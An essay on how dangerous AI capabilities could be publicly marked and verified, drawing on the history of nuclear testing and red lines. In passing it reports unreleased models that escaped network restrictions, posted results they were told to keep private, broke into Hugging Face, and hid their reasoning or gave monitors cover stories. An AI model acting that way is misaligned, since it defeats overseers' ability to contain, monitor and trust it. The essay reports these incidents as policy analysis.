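# Marking dangerous AI capabilities without public release, and verifying private demonstrations

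## What does it mean to mark a dangerous AI capability?

Marking a dangerous AI capability means establishing that some AI system can now do a specific harmful thing, so that everyone with a stake in the matter knows it and knows that the others know it. In nuclear arms control, a test explosion did this because foreign seismometers detected it. AI has no obvious equivalent. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, run models internally that the public cannot use, so a capability can exist for weeks or months before outsiders can observe it.

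### The basic terms

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause or enable severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided. A model that could break into a hospital's network has a dangerous capability even if it never does so.

A capability threshold is a level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or government has said that some action must follow. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's risk levels, includes a "critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Two weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said that Astra had reached it and that only trusted testers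 would at first get the model's strongest cyber abilities.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define a capability threshold by both a model's abilities and the adequacy of the safeguards. They reserve "red line" for abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They add that neither definition is universally accepted, and that some people define a capability threshold by ability alone and treat safeguards as the response to crossing it. That narrower definition suits marking better because it separates what a model can do from whether its developer has done enough about it.

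Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to test models for particular harmful abilities. Anthropic reported results for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models on cyber test suites such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and cited outside testing by METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do. Any score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its abilities through prompts, tools, computing time and further training. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the testers did not try hard enough.

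Releasing a model means offering it to the public, usually as a paid product. A company may use an unreleased model extensively, but outsiders cannot buy or download it. Anthropic disclosed such a model in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2 as more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic then offered to anyone outside the company. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it.

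A norm is a shared expectation about conduct whose violations people notice and penalize, whether or not a law backs it. Publishing a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and risks, is close to a norm. Anthropic publishes one with each model release, and a large developer that didn't would have to explain why to researchers and the press.

### What a public demonstration does

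A public demonstration of a capability has three effects at once, which makes them easy to confuse. It gives evidence that the capability exists. It creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. It also prompts a response, because people who have watched the demonstration, and have seen others watch it, find it hard to carry on as before.

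Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, have each promised to stop training larger models once any one of them has a system that can carry out a cyberattack unaided. Developer A tests its model privately with an outside evaluator present, and the model breaks into a practice network from start to finish. A and the evaluator now have excellent evidence that the model has this capability, but B and C have no evidence of it and go on training.

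If A writes to B and C separately and encloses the evaluator's notes, all three companies know the fact. But B doesn't know whether C also got a letter, and if B stops while C continues, B falls behind for nothing, so B waits. C reasons the same way about B. In game theory notation, where E(p) means "everyone knows p", the letters produce E(p) but not E(E(p)), and common knowledge requires that level and every further one. If A instead shows the notes to both companies in one room, the evidence is no better than it was in the letters, but B knows that C knows, and that C knows that B knows, so neither can claim ignorance to the other.

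The promise also matters because, without it, the companies in the room would share knowledge of a fact but might respond to it quite differently. The evaluator matters because, if A had only issued a press release, it would have become common knowledge only that A had made a claim.

There are already real cases of evidence without publicity. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disobeyed an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on a public website. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later, and in the meantime had celebrated the same model's mathematics without mentioning the problem. California's AI safety statute, SB 53, creates a similar gap. It requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally, but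 the reports go privately to a state emergency office. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but legislators dropped that requirement after companies opposed it. A state official may therefore hold evidence that rival developers and other governments lack, and "there's no way to know from the outside," as Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, told Transformer.

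### Why release no longer does the marking

For most of the history of large language models, public release marked new capabilities, though nobody had designed it to. When a developer put a new model on sale, rivals, researchers, reporters and officials could all try it in the same week, and each knew that the others were doing so. Anyone who doubted a claim about the model could open an account and test it. This method was imprecise, because users sometimes took months to discover what a model could do, and nobody had settled what should happen after any particular discovery. Still, the evidence was open to everyone, and the system card came out with the product.

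That arrangement fails when a developer keeps its strongest model internal, as happened with Model 2 and, largely, with Claude Mythos Preview before it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily and offered it to certain customers, but did not make it generally available. The arrangement also fails, less visibly, when the model is on sale. Anthropic released one model in two configurations. The general public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. When a member of the public asks Fable 5 to attack a server, the safeguards block the request, so the failed attempt doesn't show what the underlying model could do without them.

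Anthropic also publishes risk reports that do not wait for a model's release. It disclosed Model 2 in a 186-page report, one of a series published every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). These reports are a real gain in openness, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), an often critical commentary, credits the company for revealing things that it did not have to. It also notes that the report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before publication, and that the trust with authority to request an external review of the report had not done so. Anthropic decided when the public learned of Model 2 and wrote the description the public received.

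### The Axios report of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, described the background to that kind of disclosure. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released, and that these were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave a misleading "cover story" to the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed that such systems could be released safely. The companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. According to Business Today's summary, one option under discussion was to give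 outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics.

All of this comes from people Mills did not name, and she gave no test scores and named no threshold that the models had crossed. Other parts of the story were already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of mathematical results. Unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. On the question of control, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a journalist on the record in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as Axios reported at the time. Misalignment here means acting against the developer's intended goals.

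In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) adds that OpenAI had published safety measures on 18 November and had disclosed that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal model got past its network restrictions. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson, as quoted, confirmed or disputed how far ahead the unreleased models were.

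Anthropic's official account is more modest than the anonymous one on that point. It called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for internal work, and a smaller step than the one that produced Mythos Preview. Both accounts may be right, since three months separate them and the anonymous sources may have had later models in mind, but an outsider cannot tell.

Outsiders also cannot easily judge the motives involved. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report critics' view that the companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as incumbents. Curi, Mills and Fried respond that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded more and more frightened over months of conversation, and that these people see models the public does not. This access is a good reason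 to take the staff seriously, but because nobody else has it, outsiders cannot check what they say.

The story still had effects. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas called on his fellow Democrats to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority, and that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. This reverses the case of the three developers. A private test produces evidence that few people know about, whereas the Axios report made the staff's alarm common knowledge and prompted the beginnings of a response without evidence that the public could examine. The politicians' demands for oversight were general because they had no agreed line to point to, and so could not cite a case of someone crossing it.

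### Agreeing on a line, and proving where a model stands

One problem is agreeing on a threshold. In autumn 2024, 166 of 379 invited experts answered the survey by Schuett and colleagues. They generally wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, and most thought companies should publicly disclose a breach, but they did not agree on what else a company should do. Companies can also easily change thresholds they set for themselves. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in the same month that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level. Thezvi expects any leading developer to change or otherwise get around a threshold that its model technically crosses in a way that seems harmless.

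Even with a fixed threshold, the parties have to agree on how to measure capability, because one model can look slightly stronger than another on one test and much stronger on a second. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on a general capability index, a gap thezvi equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

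Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common measure (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). If the model gave probability p to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next, its loss on that token is −log p. The log-perplexity is the average loss over a test text, and a lower value means better predictions. OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 as skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until the tools for understanding and monitoring AI reach a concrete milestone.

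He concedes several weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Step-by-step reasoning has drastically raised models' abilities without changing their perplexity scores, so a model could gain a dangerous capability without approaching a limit based on perplexity alone. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the proposal also leaves open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it.

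The other problem is proving to outsiders whether a model has crossed the line, which raises the question of who verifies. Even the developer may be unsure. Anthropic holds that AI's contribution to its own development may become dangerous once AI progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed up the work. In August it said that it had not reached that point, but that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer measured gains in ability. Outsiders must also consider that a company may have reasons to overstate the result, to impress investors, or to understate it, to escape the duties that a threshold brings. Showing that a model has a capability also takes different evidence from showing that it lacks one. A single successful attack on a practice network, in front of a witness whom everyone trusts, shows that a model can do it, but a hundred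 failed attempts do not show that it cannot, because a better prompt or a little more training might have made the next one succeed.

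## How did overt tests come to mark the line in arms control?

Nuclear arms control posed the same two problems, how to agree on a line and how to prove which side of it a country was on. An overt test, one that outsiders can observe for themselves, did much to settle both. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each set off a first nuclear device between 1945 and 1964, and diplomats and historians date each country's nuclear status from that explosion. A test could serve this purpose even if the country did not announce it. The Soviet Union kept quiet about its first test in August 1949, but an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from it over the Pacific a few days later, and President Truman announced the test in September.

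### The explosion in law

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, made a nuclear explosion a legal dividing line. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967 (quoted in Hymans, 2010, *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*). The five countries that had tested by then could join and keep their weapons, while every other country that joined promised not to acquire any.

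The drafters chose a criterion that outsiders could check, which was whether a country had set off a device. Outsiders could not have verified how many warheads a country owned or whether those warheads would survive a flight on a missile. The words "other nuclear explosive device" also prevented a country from claiming an exemption for peaceful explosives, since a charge built to dig a canal works in the same way as a bomb.

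Separate treaties restricted testing itself. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could hope to detect the other's tests with its own instruments. They did not ban underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how many inspections such a ban would need.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. This limit was much harder to police. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, Y, from the magnitude of its seismic signal, m, using the formula m = a + b log Y, where the constants a and b have to be calibrated for each test site. The rock under the main Soviet site carried seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so American analysts who used Nevada's constants overestimated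 Soviet yields. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, arguments over Soviet cheating were still stalling the treaty in the US Senate during the Reagan years. It didn't take effect until 1990.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, so verifiers again only had to tell whether an explosion had happened, which is easier than telling whether it measured 140 kilotons or 160. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, explains in its *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five recognised nuclear powers all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. They may still carry out "subcritical" experiments, which do not produce one.

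The 1996 treaty also provided for a global monitoring network. Robert Floyd, head of the organisation that runs it, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that more than 90 percent of the planned 337 facilities were ready. Seismic stations record ground shaking, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations and laboratories check for the radioactive particles and gases that distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one.

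All these data go to Vienna, where the 188 countries that have signed the treaty can use them. Sharing the data matters for common knowledge as much as for detection. When only a few intelligence services had good instruments, other governments learned of a foreign test if one of those services chose to tell them, and had to take its word. Now officials in Brasília, Washington and Moscow can look at the same signal, and each knows that the others have it. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and kept operating them after it withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023.

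### A first test, or enough material for a bomb?

A test proves that a country can set off a nuclear device, but a country that has never tested may still have one. Some analysts therefore want to draw the line earlier, when a country has enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction) to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, calls this amount a "significant quantity", which is about 25 kilograms for weapon-grade uranium.

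Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, argued for this earlier line in 1979. He reasoned that a government that can assemble a bomb within days can threaten its neighbours as effectively as one that already has a bomb. Henry Sokolski and his colleagues later used the same reasoning to argue that governments should read the NPT as a ban on acquiring bomb material at all, because inspectors could not give timely warning once the material existed.

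Hymans defends the test as the line because a blast of several kilotons is a physical fact that governments can't exaggerate or play down. Fissile material sits in guarded buildings, so estimates of it involve guesswork and invite political abuse. A country can also have the material without building a weapon. Japan has separated enough plutonium for thousands of bombs and built none. Hymans calls the test the obvious "focal point", the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people settle on without discussion because each expects the others to choose it. He thinks moving the line back to fissile material would make it unclear who had crossed it. It could also imply to leaders in a country like Japan that they had already gone nuclear, and so relieve them of a decision that most leaders have been reluctant to take.

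His main evidence comes from North Korea. In November 1993 American intelligence agencies judged it more likely than not that the country had one or two nuclear weapons, based on how much plutonium it might have extracted. By 2002 the CIA was telling Congress, without that caveat, that North Korea had at least one. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, yielded less than a kiloton and was the weakest first test by any country. Documents that it handed over in 2008 reportedly showed that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992. On this evidence, the United States had based its policy for more than a decade on weapons that did not exist. Hymans concluded that in 2006 North Korea was still not a nuclear weapon state. Much larger tests have since shown that it is one, but his criticism of the earlier estimates stands.

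For a country within range of the weapons, however, an overestimate may do less harm than a surprise. In 2012 President Obama said that the United States would not accept an Iranian nuclear weapon. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, drew his line at the capability to build one, which Israeli officials put at 240 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium. Hymans and Gratias (2013), in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, traced this disagreement to the question of whether Iran would test a weapon before fielding any. If it would, Obama could safely wait, but if it might skip the test, he could not. They expected Iran to test, because only Israel had clearly built an arsenal without doing so and because Iran habitually tested new missiles before deploying them. But Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, had said that if Iran's policy was to go up to the threshold and stop, he did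 not know how anyone would verify that it had not assembled a weapon.

Governments have since acted on a rival's nuclear material before any test. Levite and Dalton, in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, quote Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, as saying that enriching uranium to 60 percent had in essence made Iran a "threshold nuclear weapon state". In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, although Iran had not tested a weapon. A government that wants to stop a rival from gaining the ability to build a weapon has to act before a test, on evidence that others can dispute.

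Hymans accepts part of this objection. He would keep the test as the marker, but with less confidence when a military organisation runs the programme, because soldiers may value surprise more than showing strength publicly. By his count, ten countries have either tested a device or fielded untested weapons. The four whose programmes were not under military control all tested first, while only three of the six military programmes certainly did. Ten cases are too few to support much of a theory, and he offers his only as a starting point.

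### When capability and test come apart

Israel had usable nuclear weapons by about 1973, and perhaps as early as 1967. It has never acknowledged them and has apparently never tested one. Its leaders promised that Israel would not be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. When American officials asked in 1968 what this meant, Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, replied that an untested and unpublicized weapon had not been introduced, so by that definition Israel could build an arsenal and keep its promise.

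In September 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding. The historian Avner Cohen, whom Hymans and Gratias follow, describes it as American toleration of the Israeli bomb "as long as Israel did not acknowledge it in public". The United States kept sending Israel aid and advanced weapons, even as Congress passed stricter laws against the spread of nuclear weapons. Egypt, Israel's main military opponent, largely went along with the official story until the war of 1973. The American government had good evidence of the arsenal, but no public event had forced it to apply its own policy, and the 1969 understanding helped to prevent one.

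India, by contrast, tested long before it had an arsenal. In May 1974 it set off a device underground and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Hymans puts the yield at perhaps two to four kilotons, low enough that Indian scientists thought they needed another test before they could field a weapon. In Jo and Gartzke's dataset on the spread of nuclear weapons, India made none until the late 1980s. Calling the explosion peaceful would have made no difference under Article IX, but India had not signed the NPT and had in any case tested seven years too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. Governments therefore agreed that India had exploded a nuclear device but not on what status that gave it. The main exporters of nuclear technology still responded by forming a group to coordinate their export controls.

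India tested again in May 1998, this time with the declared aim of building weapons, and Pakistan followed within weeks. American law required sanctions against both countries for detonating nuclear devices, and President Clinton imposed them. Both countries tested before their arsenals were ready. India still had months of engineering ahead of it, and Pervez Musharraf, later Pakistan's president, said his country had no operational weapons until about a year after its tests. Hymans counts this delay as an advantage of using tests as the marker, because it gives other governments time to think before the weapons are ready. Both countries also learned from their tests. Samar Mubarakmand, a leading Pakistani physicist, said Pakistan should thank India for the chance to validate its design.

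A much more ambiguous case came on 22 September 1979, when an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. A nuclear fireball in the air appears to flash twice because its shock wave briefly hides it. In 1980 a White House panel of scientists concluded that the signal had probably not come from a nuclear explosion and might have come from a small meteoroid hitting the satellite. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Naval Research Laboratory thought it was a test. The suspects were South Africa and Israel, acting separately or together. An atmospheric test by either would have broken the 1963 treaty, which both had joined. Neither was penalized, because nobody could establish who was responsible or even whether there had been an explosion.

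Hymans and Gratias lean towards the view that South Africa secretly tested a nuclear weapon, based on circumstantial evidence, and they use the case to support their claim that countries nearly always test before they field weapons. Whether the test happened is still disputed. Even if it did, the case does little to show that tests work as a public marker, because a secret test may reassure the engineers who carry it out but gives other governments no evidence they can agree on.

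South Africa went on to build six bombs. They used the gun-type design, which fires one piece of uranium into another. The design is so simple that the United States dropped such a bomb on Hiroshima without testing one first. In 1977 a Soviet satellite had spotted South Africa preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, and the government had backed down under pressure from Moscow, Washington and other capitals. During the 1980s it was ready to set off a weapon as a warning if its military position became desperate. Instead it dismantled the bombs, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993. Foreign governments had strongly suspected for years that the arsenal existed, but this was the first public confirmation.

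### Testing, use and possession

The norm against testing nuclear weapons is separate from the nuclear taboo, which concerns their use in war. A country could break either one without breaking the other, by testing a weapon without attacking anyone or by attacking with a weapon it had never tested. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders came to see the use of nuclear weapons in war as illegitimate, and that fear of retaliation alone cannot explain why nobody has used one since 1945. Countries carried out most of their test explosions in the decades when, by her account, this taboo was growing stronger.

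A more recent norm, like the test ban, applies to a visible act. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a ground-launched missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct such destructive tests. About three dozen countries have since made the same promise, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China among those opposed.

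A country that makes the promise may still keep its anti-satellite missiles, improve them and fire them at an empty point in space. A ban on the weapons themselves would have been far harder to check, because a missile built to intercept warheads may also be able to hit a satellite. A destructive test leaves debris that several countries can track with their own radars. The United States also gave up little by making the promise, because it had already shown in 1985 and 2008 that it could destroy a satellite. Russia, China and India, the other three countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, have not joined.

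### Where the testing norm stands in late 2026

The 1996 treaty has never come into force, yet countries have largely kept to it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. North Korea carried out the last confirmed one in 2017. Although 179 countries have ratified the treaty, it cannot take effect until 44 particular countries have done so, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

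On 29 October 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests and others missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clear this up. The experts in Losey (2025), *Experts*, agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and gain a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

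In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a concealed nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said China had used "decoupling". PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* describes this as setting off the device in an underground cavity that limits the seismic waves. Another American official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denies the accusation.

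The monitoring network could not determine whether a nuclear test had taken place. It recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but it can identify nuclear tests only if they are equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, Floyd said in a statement from the CTBTO (2026), the test-ban organisation. He had earlier said the network detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found no indicators of a test, though a small, muffled explosion might leave few.

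Hymans wrote in 2010 that modern sensors had ended the option of a secret test. That still looks right for explosions of a kiloton or more, unless the tester muffles ("decouples") them. But the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, including those well below the level at which the network can identify a test, and an accusation about one that small can be as hard to resolve as the Vela flash. American scientists are trying to narrow this gap. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports on an experiment with conventional explosives that should help them recognise decoupled tests. On-site inspections would help too, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. Some 250 experts have already rehearsed one in Namibia.

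For now the norm is holding, though under strain. Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in September 2026 that no country was openly violating the treaty and that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive tests, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. Later that month Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium. It said Russia would keep to its own moratorium but would respond if the United States tested, according to *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*, Floyd said that a test by one major power could set off a domino effect. Trump justifies his order by saying that Russia and China already test in secret, which both deny. The dispute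 among the three governments over who has broken the norm suggests that they still expect a breach to have consequences.

### What made the explosion a good marker

Other governments can detect a large nuclear test without the tester's consent because seismic waves and radioactive gases cross borders. Since the 1990s, most governments have been able to examine the same data.

Whether a nuclear device exploded is also nearly a yes-or-no question, so governments do not have to agree on a scale first, as they had to for the 150-kiloton limit. The doubtful cases are very small explosions, such as North Korea's failed test in 2006 and a possible test in China in 2020.

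A nuclear test can usually be attributed to a country, because seismologists can locate an underground explosion and governments can hold the country that controls the site responsible. The Vela flash came from above open ocean, which is one reason no country has been held responsible for it.

Finally, a test is hard to fake. A government can bluff about its stock of plutonium, and Hymans and Gratias think that North Korea did so successfully for years. But a country that cannot build a nuclear device cannot produce a blast of many kilotons with the right radioactive traces. Concealing an ability is much easier, because a country only has to avoid testing. The absence of a test would have been poor evidence that Israel in 1975 or South Africa in 1985 lacked the ability to build a bomb.

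## Can an AI capability have a line as clear as a nuclear explosion?

No AI capability that developers now test for has a boundary as sharp as a nuclear explosion, because AI models gradually get better at tasks like breaking into networks or planning laboratory work. But people can keep to a boundary that does not exist in nature, as the armies in Korea did when they settled near a line of latitude. An AI line could work the same way if developers and governments agreed on something conspicuous. The best candidate is completing a named test under rules everyone accepts beforehand. Most thresholds that companies have written so far are too vague for this.

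### Why some lines hold

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling asked how enemies who can barely communicate manage to limit a war. Each side would rather stop somewhere than fight without limit. Each will stop where it expects the other to stop, and that expectation depends on what the other side expects. Many stopping places would work, so reasoning alone cannot pick one. The two sides converge on a place that stands out, because each can see that it also stands out to the other.

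An army that retreats to a river can make a stand there, and its enemy will expect it to. If it gives up the river, no later position looks like a place to stop. Bargaining over shares works the same way. Someone who lowers a demand from 60 percent to 50 can hold firm there, but someone who lowers it to 49 appears likely to keep conceding. The person who holds at 50 may have no strong argument for that number, but can at least point out that there is no other obvious place to stop.

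Schelling concluded that such a limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not only in degree. The European powers did not use poison gas against each other's armies in the Second World War. A ban on all gas avoided the questions that a partial ban would have raised about how much, where and against whom. In Korea the United States kept to a distinction between atomic weapons and all others, and Schelling thought a limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to keep. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces a passage that makes the same point about the number of weapons: if a country may use ten nuclear weapons, why not eleven, or a hundred?

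The same question applies to a test score. Suppose several developers promise to stop training once a model scores 80% on some benchmark. A company whose model scores 81% will ask what is special about 80%, and its rivals will have no good answer. The limit on perplexity that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed has the same weakness, because a model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 is hardly different from one at 0.70.

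In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), the political scientist Dan Altman treats a crisis as a contest in which one state sets red lines and the other looks for gains it can take without crossing them. He collected every seizure of territory by this method since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a grey area, such as a stretch of ambiguous border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries.

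In his account, four weaknesses in a line invite such moves. A line is arbitrary if nothing sets it apart from the points on either side. It is imprecise if the parties cannot tell which acts would cross it, as with Israel's promise not to "introduce" nuclear weapons. It is unverifiable if they cannot find out whether someone has crossed it. It is incomplete if it leaves open another route to the same end, as a ban on extracting plutonium would if it did not cover uranium enrichment.

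By this standard a nuclear test is a good line but an incomplete one, because a country can build a bomb without testing it.

Even a well-drawn line works only if the parties would rather keep it than break it. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* objects that Altman's approach assumes states are reluctant to use force first, which India and Pakistan have not been. The four weaknesses he identifies show how a line can fail even when the parties have some wish to respect it, or at least to avoid openly breaking it. Companies that depend on investors, customers and regulators probably have that wish most of the time.

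### The thresholds on offer

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, under the April 2025 version, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

OpenAI has also applied the High label as a precaution. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* (2026), an essay on the failure of AI red lines, quotes the company as treating one launch as High in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the models met its definition. That is a sensible way to handle risk, but it weakens the label as a marker, because an outsider who sees "High" learns only that OpenAI could not rule the capability out, not that anyone has demonstrated it.

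Anthropic's CB-1 level covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. The company's earlier threshold for such weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use them. Two competent biologists could watch the same student work with the same model and disagree about whether the help was significant. They could also disagree about whether a modified version of a known virus was novel.

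For its thresholds on automating its own research, Anthropic has had to rely partly on opinion. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so they no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out a higher level of autonomy. According to a commenter on the essay, Anthropic then asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level worker at the company within three months. Eleven said no and five said yes or probably. Anthropic interviewed the five again but not the eleven, which the commenter called asymmetric scrutiny. The split in their first answers shows how far judges can differ, even when they are colleagues who worked with the same model and answered the same question.

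The essay also gives an example of an incomplete line. Anthropic's earlier threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company said it focused mainly on biological risks with the largest consequences. One commenter defended the neglect of chemical weapons, arguing that a mass attack takes industrial quantities and hands-on skill, and that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $30 million on its plant. The essay's author replied that the equipment costs far less and that a model could guide a novice through the work. Even if the commenter is right and the gap does little harm, a government would learn little about chemical weapons from a statement that a model had not crossed the threshold.

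Google sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could raise the risk of severe harm without added safeguards. It also sets lower alert scores so that its staff have some warning before a model reaches a level. The alert scores are more precise than the levels, but Google chooses them and judges the results.

The international efforts are broader and less specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or how people would use it. Two companies with identical models could therefore both keep the promise but stop at different points.

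*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why no single type of threshold has become standard. Computing power is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to danger. The European Union uses it to place extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Risk matters most, and other industries set limits on it. American aviation rules, for instance, allow less than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and a company that had to stay below a risk limit would have a reason to produce low estimates. The paper therefore recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk to help decide where to set them.

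Two years later the estimates had not become much firmer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods. The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft can fail, but nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose model.

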